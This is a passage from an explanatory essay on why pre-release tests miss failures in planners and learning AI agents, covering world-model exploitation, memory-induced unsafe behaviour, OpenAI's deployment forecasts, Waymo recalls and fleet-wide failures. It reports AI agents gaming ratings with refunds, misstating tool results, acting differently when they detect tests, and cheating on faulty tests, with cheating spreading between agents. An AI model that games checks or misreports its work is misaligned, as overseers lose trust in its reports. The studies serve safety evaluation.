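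The policy ran 3,000 simulated kitchen tasks with and without the planner, using the same starting conditions and random seed each time. The planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. It prevented 369 failures but caused 102 runs to fail that would have succeeded without it. It had stepped in on 16 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, or about 350, and made roughly three in ten of those fail.

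In this design, a run in which the planner never steps in is identical to a run without the planner. An earlier test of the policy therefore still covers those runs, but all others need new evidence.

Crosby and colleagues also limit the search to combinations of movements that are common in the recorded data. They write that this reduces the planner's exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Success fell by one point. As with the cube in Tian and colleagues' study, a plan made of common movements can still exploit the model.

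A real robot arm's success rate at opening a lunchbox rose from 40 percent in 120 trials to 60 percent in 50 trials. The planner stepped in during 34 of those 50 trials, but 20 of the 34 still failed, so detecting trouble was easier than finding a plan that fixed it.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Agents built on language models can learn in all three ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after each kind of change. Models that trained on tasks they generated themselves became less safe in every case tested, even when the new data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

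Another experiment changed only the procedure around the model. An automatic optimiser searched for the best way to organise coding work and selected a procedure that writes three solutions and combines them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was often the most harmful one when the request was malicious.

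Memory also had a large effect. A coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of malicious requests, down from 99.4 percent, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not rules raised refusals to only 66.9 percent.

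The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began using refunds to earn ratings. A clean test result from round 50 would therefore have been out of date by round 60.

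A rise in failures over time can also come from harder requests. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that violations in one stream of office emails rose even for an agent with no memory. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved a copy of the agent's memory every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory handled the request safely. In two simulated offices, violations rose to between 30 and 50 percent with several designs that search widely through old records, but stayed at about 10 to 20 percent with short-term memory. The test used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these are not rates for everyday use. No attacker was involved. In one typical failure, an agent reuses one patient's details in a reply to another.

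Skills saved during an attack can cause harm after the attacker has gone. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, kept only the skills the agents had saved, and then gave them three new harmless tasks. For example, an agent might save a routine that sets up a code repository but also sends private files to an outside address, and later follow the whole routine. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new tasks. The average rate of harm was 13.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when every earlier task was harmless.

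Harmless experience did not remove an unsafe skill once an agent had saved it. In one agent, checking skills at both saving and reuse cut harm from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but also cut the share of new tasks completed from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. A gentler version of the checks kept completion at 52.0 percent and harm at 5.3 percent.

### Repairs that come after the failure

Learning can also improve safety. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports steady gains for a simulated household agent that checks lessons before writing them to memory. At first, the agent's basic rules raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 17.8 to 20.0 percent but lowered overall completion from 63.3 to 60.0 percent. For example, it turned off a tap before the cup was full. With experience, it learned when to take precautions.

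A frozen planner, by contrast, can keep making the same mistake. Suppose a world model has 100 separate errors, each of which causes a failure in one decision in 10,000. Over 100,000 decisions, a frozen planner fails about 1,000 times. A planner that permanently repairs each error after one failure fails about 100 times. If every second repair creates a new error of the same kind, it fails about 200 times.

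But both planners have their first failure after about 100 decisions on average. Learning from failures makes them recur less often but doesn't delay the first one, so it doesn't help where the first failure could be a disaster, as in Boney and colleagues' reactor. Retraining before release on errors the planner finds avoids this problem because the failures happen in a simulator. After release, learning can prevent a disaster only if the system can first learn from a near miss or a harmless mistake.

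### Which updates need a new test?

Medical devices that learn raise the same question, and the United States has rules for them. Since December 2022, a maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A change that follows the approved plan needs no further application under the law (govinfo, *Predetermined change control plans for devices*). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023), the 2023 draft recommended limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes with acceptance criteria set in advance, and asked makers to say whether software or a person would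 implement each change. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) notes that a change outside the plan, or a departure from the plan's methods, requires a new submission.

For the robot, such a plan might let the weight b vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The carpet would soon push b out of that range and trigger a new test. An acceptance criterion could require developers to rescore a stored set of plans known to fail and to block any update that ranks one of them first. If the set included the plan to drive straight at the wall, this check would catch the bad update without moving the robot. It can't detect failing plans nobody has stored, so larger updates still need a fresh run of the planner.

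Counsel Stack's copy of the statute allows approval only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A planner should likewise pass its test with learning switched off, so that there is a safe version to return to. According to govinfo, the law also allows only the version from before the planned changes to serve as a predicate, an existing device that a maker cites to show that a new one is equivalent. The same principle would stop a planner from getting much worse through a series of small updates. If each update may score one point lower than the last, ten updates can lower the score by ten points. Comparing every update with the original release limits the total loss to one point.

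The precedent fits best when developers can list the changes in advance. They might list "new weights for floor friction", but not every skill an agent will write for itself. For changes they can't list, they can set rules by type, requiring a full test after any new tool, data source or search method is added, and a check of every saved skill before it is reused. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) copies an agent's stored memories and skills at checkpoints and tests the copy on tasks held back from learning. This lets developers test a released agent's current memory without interrupting its work. The tests must include harmful requests as well as ordinary ones. In Mao and colleagues' study, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

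## What do new tasks, users and surroundings add?

Even if a planner's weights stay fixed after release, it can exploit errors in its model that it missed in testing, because people give it new goals. The planner ranks plans by how close the model predicts they will come to the goal, so a new goal can put a plan with a wrong prediction first, even though the predictions haven't changed. A prediction that was right in testing can also be wrong in new surroundings.

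### Two goals on one floor

Before any repairs, the two-room robot's model still predicts that the robot can drive through the faulty corner of the wall. Positions are in metres along a straight line from the left room to the right, with a charging dock at 1, the wall at 5 and a shelf at 8. The planner scores three plans. The first ends at the dock, and the second goes through the door and stops at 7.8. The model predicts both correctly. The third plan drives into the faulty corner. The model predicts that it will end at 8, but it ends at 5.

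| Plan | Predicted distance to dock | True distance to dock | Predicted distance to shelf | True distance to shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | 0 m | 0 m | 7 m | 7 m |
| Go through the door | 6.8 m | 6.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Drive into the faulty corner | 7 m | 4 m | 0 m | 3 m |

Changing the goal from the dock to the shelf moves the faulty plan from last to first in the ranking, and the robot drives into the wall. The model, the planner and the three plans stay the same.

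The model is wrong by three metres about where the third plan ends, but the effect of this error on the score depends on the goal. It makes the plan look three metres worse than it is for reaching the dock, and three metres better than it is for reaching the shelf. Write f̂(a) for the predicted end of plan a, f(a) for its true end and g for the goal. The error f̂(a) − f(a) does not involve g, but the amount by which the model underestimates the plan's cost does:

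|f(a) − g| − |f̂(a) − g|

For any goal, this amount is at most the size of the error. Developers who record where each tested plan ended, as well as whether it succeeded, can therefore rescore those plans for a new goal without rerunning them. But the records from a planner's own runs will contain few plans that were unattractive under the tested goals.

A larger search budget for the dock goal would not fill that gap, because plans near the corner score badly for that goal, so the cross-entropy method soon stops sampling them.

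The mix of goals therefore matters as much as their number. Suppose goals near the shelf make up 0.1 percent of the developers' test problems but 20 percent of the robot's work after release. A test on 148 random problems has an 86 percent chance of including no such goal, and the robot then fails on a fifth of its tasks after release. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, these goals are 200 times as frequent after release as in testing. Even many test problems may not help if they all come from one task, since adversarial rates differ widely between tasks.

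A user can have the same effect without naming a new destination. If the user asks the robot to hurry, the score has to count time as well as distance, and the planner starts to favour sharp turns at full speed. A model trained on slow driving may predict those turns badly. These errors did no harm while the planner had no reason to drive fast.

A prediction that was correct in the test can become wrong when the surroundings change. Suppose someone closes the door between the rooms, and the model wasn't trained on closed doors. It still predicts that the second plan will end 20 centimetres from the shelf, but the robot will now stop at the door. Repeating the test won't reveal the error unless the developers also close the door in the simulator.

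### OpenAI's forecasts for its own models

So a test can differ from real use in what people ask for, and it can reproduce the surroundings imperfectly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the two effects, though for a chatbot. It describes how OpenAI forecasts a new ChatGPT model's misbehaviour from people's conversations with the previous model.

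1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a language model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

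Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Some categories cover content the model should not write, such as hate speech or help with self-harm, and others cover deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

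The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the most common category was more than 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcome. GPT-5.2's rates correlate with GPT-5.4's actual rates about as well as the forecasts do, both at just under 0.9. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes, but their test did not support this.

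The forecasts did better where behaviour changed. In 11 categories, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in eight of them the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Over all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of such changes. OpenAI also keeps difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. In the categories they cover, tests using these prompts predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the simulation. Difficult prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

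These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

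The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming the rate would be the same as GPT-5.2's would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The team registered its first forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The figures above come from a revised set that it filed in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model.

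### Changed prompts or an unfaithful test?

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4 in each category:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations that people had with GPT-5.2.
- B comes from GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself.
- C is the actual rate after release.

A and B differ only in the conversations, so the ratio A/B measures the effect of changed prompts. B and C involve the same model and the same period of use, so B/C measures how far the simulation departs from the real service. The two effects multiply to give the total error:

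A/C = (A/B) · (B/C)

If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 80, changed prompts account for a factor of two and the test environment for a factor of four. The effects can also cancel. If A and C are both 10 and B is 20, the forecast is exactly right even though each effect alone is a factor of two.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight.

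Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the simulated replies, which differed from that of the live service. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because an agent that edits files or sends requests depends on things outside the conversation, and testers often can't rebuild them as they were. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

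To remedy this, they had another language model imitate the tools, and tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is a problem for anyone testing a system whose search may lead it down new paths.

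A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which can distort the result. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, and their results on all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

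Users' prompts changed little between successive GPT-5 models, which served much the same people within a few months. When the team replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a typical category, a model's rate varied more while it was in use than it changed from that model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the model's standing instructions in those months. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in a model's abilities, and that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

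The study counts misbehaviour in single chat replies, which involve no search over a world model and no predicted cost. A modest change in users' prompts changed the rates by a factor of 2.5 at most, but a new goal can change a planner's behaviour much more. On the robot's floor, changing the goal from the dock to the shelf moved the faulty plan from last place to first. The finding about the environment is more likely to apply to planners, because their developers also rely on a simulator that may differ from the real world in ways they haven't noticed.

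### Waymo's recalls

Robotaxis show what can happen when a system that plans its own actions meets unfamiliar surroundings. Waymo runs its robotaxis without drivers and reports any safety defects it finds in its software to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2025, NHTSA said the cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were driving about two million more each week.

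In November 2025, Waymo started offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Recalls followed over freeways and several other situations:

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved on too early | Software update in November 2025 |
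| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected deep water, slowed down and kept going | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 cars entered construction zones in April and May | Freeway driving restricted, then a software update in June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November | Freeway driving stopped, with no software fix yet |
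| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision after something blocked the car's view of an officer | Software update completed on 6 November |

The flood recall began with an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The failure was therefore in the car's response to the hazard, not its detection. That day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Three weeks later, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development in a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

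In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes more than one way its cars entered closed areas on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes from the adjacent lane. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

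The second cause resembles the change of goal on the robot's floor. Moving away from a hazard is usually sensible on an open freeway, but beside a row of cones the same priority can lead a car to prefer a closed lane. The June update made the cars give construction zones more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

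The incidents resumed in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June update may have been incomplete, or the closed-lane incidents may have a separate cause.

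The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection. A car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that such cases are hard because police can suspend the normal rules of the road on the spot, and people then rely on social cues to decide what to do.

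### The school-bus fix

Waymo's filing on school buses gives the most detailed explanation. The cars had long had a feature that made them move when they blocked a bus or another priority vehicle, and it had caused no trouble with stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. When some cars stopped for a school bus, the software then classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

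This recall is the closest of them all to a model error, because a changed prediction led the cars to a bad choice. But the filing does not show that a search chose to keep driving because the model rated that option too highly. A fixed rule to make way for priority vehicles would have had the same result.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test drive of 500,000 miles on the same mix of roads would have had roughly a 65 percent chance of producing no citations. Citations undercount the incidents, since the school district in Austin, Texas, alone documented 19 violations. Still, a failure that is rare per mile can be common per encounter with a stopped school bus, and a test made up entirely of those encounters would have given many more chances to find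 it.

The filing states that Waymo released the fix "following successful validation" but doesn't describe the validation. Neither this filing nor the flood and construction-zone filings discuss simulated driving, so they don't show whether Waymo had simulated these situations and missed the problem, or had never simulated them.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the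 incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year after it. If the fix had halved the rate of incidents throughout that time, about three-quarters of them would still have come after it. A complete fix, however, would have left no later incidents with the same cause. The new query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

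The recalls are evidence that Waymo's cars handled some situations badly after release, but not that a planner exploited a model error, because the filings don't include the plans the cars considered or the outcomes they predicted. The recalls also don't show that more simulation would have missed the failures. They are limited evidence about overall safety, since most of the incidents behind them involved no collision and Waymo claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

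Waymo first responded to problems with floods and freeways by restricting where its cars could drive. This keeps a planner out of conditions it handles badly, even before anyone finds the fault in its software. Restrictions work best for conditions the company can recognise in advance, such as freeways. Waymo can't list every intersection where a police officer will start directing traffic.

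## How much do many copies running at once add?

Each Waymo car runs its own copy of the same driving system, so the company's restrictions and software updates reach all of its cars. The recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers. Developers usually test a few copies and then release thousands.

More copies make more decisions, so rare failures turn up sooner. A flaw that all copies share can make many of them fail on the same day. One copy can also pass a bad discovery on to others, and copies working in the same place change the world that each copy's model predicts. Testing copies one at a time measures how often a single decision fails, so it can be used to estimate how many failures the extra decisions will cause, but not whether failures will coincide or spread.

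### More decisions at the same failure rate

Running more copies of a planner increases the number of failures without changing the failure rate that the developers measured. If one random plan in a million is adversarial and outranks every sound plan, a robot that scores 9,000 plans per decision fails in about 0.9 percent of its decisions. When each robot in a fleet of 4,000 makes one decision, the fleet scores 36 million plans and about 36 robots fail. A single robot that scored 36 million plans for one decision would almost certainly fail, but that would be one failure instead of 36.

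The number of failures can still be large. A planner that passes all 148 test problems could still have a 2 percent failure rate. If 4,000 copies each made 100 decisions a day, that rate would mean 8,000 failures a day.

A much rarer failure might affect each robot on one day in 100,000. On average, a single test robot would run for 274 years before it failed, but a fleet of 4,000 would have its first failure after about 25 days. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than this, developers would need 300,000 robot-days without a failure, or 75 days of running the whole fleet. Before release, they have to extrapolate from fewer robot-days.

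### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a language model's tests to its behaviour after release. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. If a test draws one answer per prompt and all of them are acceptable, developers have nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with p of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both probably pass a one-answer test, but the first is far more dangerous.

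1. Collect test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after release.
2. Measure p for each prompt, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the most dangerous prompt.

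The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, called Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b

The slope a is negative, so the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same number. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast p is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A model that would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts answered once each could then, after release, receive a prompt on which it produces the behaviour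 one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

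The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. More test data helped. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Danger can come from many low-risk prompts together, as well as from the worst prompt. If each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, 500,000 prompts have a 99 percent chance of producing it at least once. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

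These results all assume that the prompts in testing and after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new ways. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than billions.

Developers could try the same method on a planner by running the search many times on each test problem, with different random draws, and using the share of runs that end in an adversarial plan as p. But if only one goal in 10,000 makes the faulty corner attractive, a test of 1,000 goals will probably include none of these. The ten highest scores will then come from other, milder errors, and the line fitted to them would miss the corner. A change in the mix of goals after release, like the robot's change from the dock to the shelf, would make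 the forecast fail even sooner.

### Failures on the same day

Consider two fleets of 4,000 robots. In one, each robot fails independently on one day in 100,000. In the other, all 4,000 fail together on one day in 100,000 and never otherwise. Both fleets average 14.6 failures a year, but ten years of operation look very different:

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in ten years | 146 | 146 |
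| Chance of no failure in ten years | practically zero | 96.4% |
| Chance of a day with two or more failures | 94% | 3.6% |
| Chance of a day with three or more failures | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Failures on the worst day | most likely 2 | 0 or 4,000 |

A repair crew that can handle two breakdowns a day is enough for the first fleet, but not for the second on the day when 4,000 robots stop. The first fleet's developers also see about 15 independent failures in the first year, so they know to look for the cause. The second fleet will most likely run for ten years without a failure, whether or not it has the flaw.

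Adding copies to a test does little to rule out shared failures. If all 4,000 robots run for 75 days without a failure, independent failures happen no more than once per 100,000 robot-days. But the test still covers only 75 days, so all the robots could still fail together as often as once every 25 days.

Most real fleets are somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always coincide. For estimating the failure rate, n copies are worth only

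n / (1 + (n−1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.01, 4,000 copies are worth about 98, and no number of copies is worth more than 100.

Copies that share a flaw do not necessarily fail at the same time. Every robot may make the same faulty prediction about the corner, but only those with a goal beyond the wall will act on it. Many copies fail on the same day if an event such as a power cut or a software update puts them in the triggering situation at once.

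In Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, the cars shared a flaw and, to some extent, the conditions that triggered it. The company estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect, according to its filing with NHTSA. The 13 incidents it dated fell on three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Spread at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, they would typically have fallen on about 11 different days. Several cars may have met the same closure, though Waymo doesn't state how many sites were involved. The shared code also made the repair quick to distribute. Waymo began the update on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. A fast update can also spread a new flaw, as the school-bus software did in September 2025.

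On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). Police initially blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). In July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, and that each had then followed its minimum-risk rule, which was to stop where it was (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). The stopped cars blocked main roads, and other drivers ran into the backs of some of them.

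If one car loses its connection on a quiet street, stopping is a reasonable response. The stopping rule could have passed a test of single cars, because the harm came largely from a hundred cars following it at the same time. No planner had to exploit a model error to cause that harm. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires automated driving systems to handle a lost connection with their own on-board controls.

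### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also influence each other by sharing their work. Vaid (2026) measured this effect in agents built on language models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The study is about cheating on tasks, not errors in a world model, but it is direct evidence that copies do not always behave like independent draws.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and report any problem they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in most of the 17 experiments. This model cheated 7 percent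 of the time when working alone.

In one experiment, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

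The first model cheated more here than when working alone, even when it had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced a similar gap in an earlier experiment to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated, 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code, and 191 live agents. Each live agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 percent of the time.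 A 30 percent share is about 57 cheaters per network. If every live agent had cheated independently at the 2 percent rate, there would have been about four.

The gap between 44 and 2 percent probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems lead to more cheating than others, so an agent working on one of them is more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours that cheat. The figures in the table are better evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

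Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 percent copied one the system had accepted. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds.

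The habit carried over to new problems only in some conditions. When agents continued in the same conversation, they cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent of the time if their first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such a chain would start by itself.

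### When planners share their plans

Planners could pass on a model error in a similar way. Suppose the two-room robots share a library of high-scoring plans and start each search from those plans. Suppose also that one search in a million reaches the faulty corner. If 4,000 robots each run 250 searches a day, about one robot a day will find it. Without the library, only that robot drives into the wall. If it uploads the plan as soon as the model has scored it, every other robot with the same goal starts its search from that plan and may drive into the wall too. The chance of reaching the corner then rises above one in a million, and a test of separate robots would not have included the library that raises it.

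If a robot uploads a plan only after carrying it out and comparing the result with the prediction, a bad plan never enters the library. Sharing repairs can even reduce failures. Suppose every robot's model has the same 100 errors, and each error is permanently repaired after one failure. If 4,000 robots learn separately, they will eventually fail 400,000 times in total, but if every repair reaches all robots at once, they will fail only about 100 times.

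### When one car's model meets 4,000 cars

Even copies that share nothing can affect each other by acting in the same place. Suppose a company runs robotaxis in a city with two roads to the airport. The main road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 of the company's robotaxis on it. The side road always takes 25 minutes. In testing, the company sends one car. Its model predicts 10 minutes on the main road, and the trip takes less than a second longer.

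After release, 4,000 cars set out at the same time. Each car's model predicts 10 minutes on the main road, so all the cars take it, and the trip takes 50 minutes. If the models are then updated to predict 50 minutes for the main road, all 4,000 cars switch to the side road and leave the main road empty. Live data showing a clear main road would send them all back. Both roads would take 25 minutes if 1,500 cars used the main road, but no car's planner will find this split using a model that leaves out the other cars' choices.

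The model's error in the test was tiny because the test contained only one car. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, a main road with 4,000 robotaxis never appeared in the test, so the error measured there puts no limit on the error after release.

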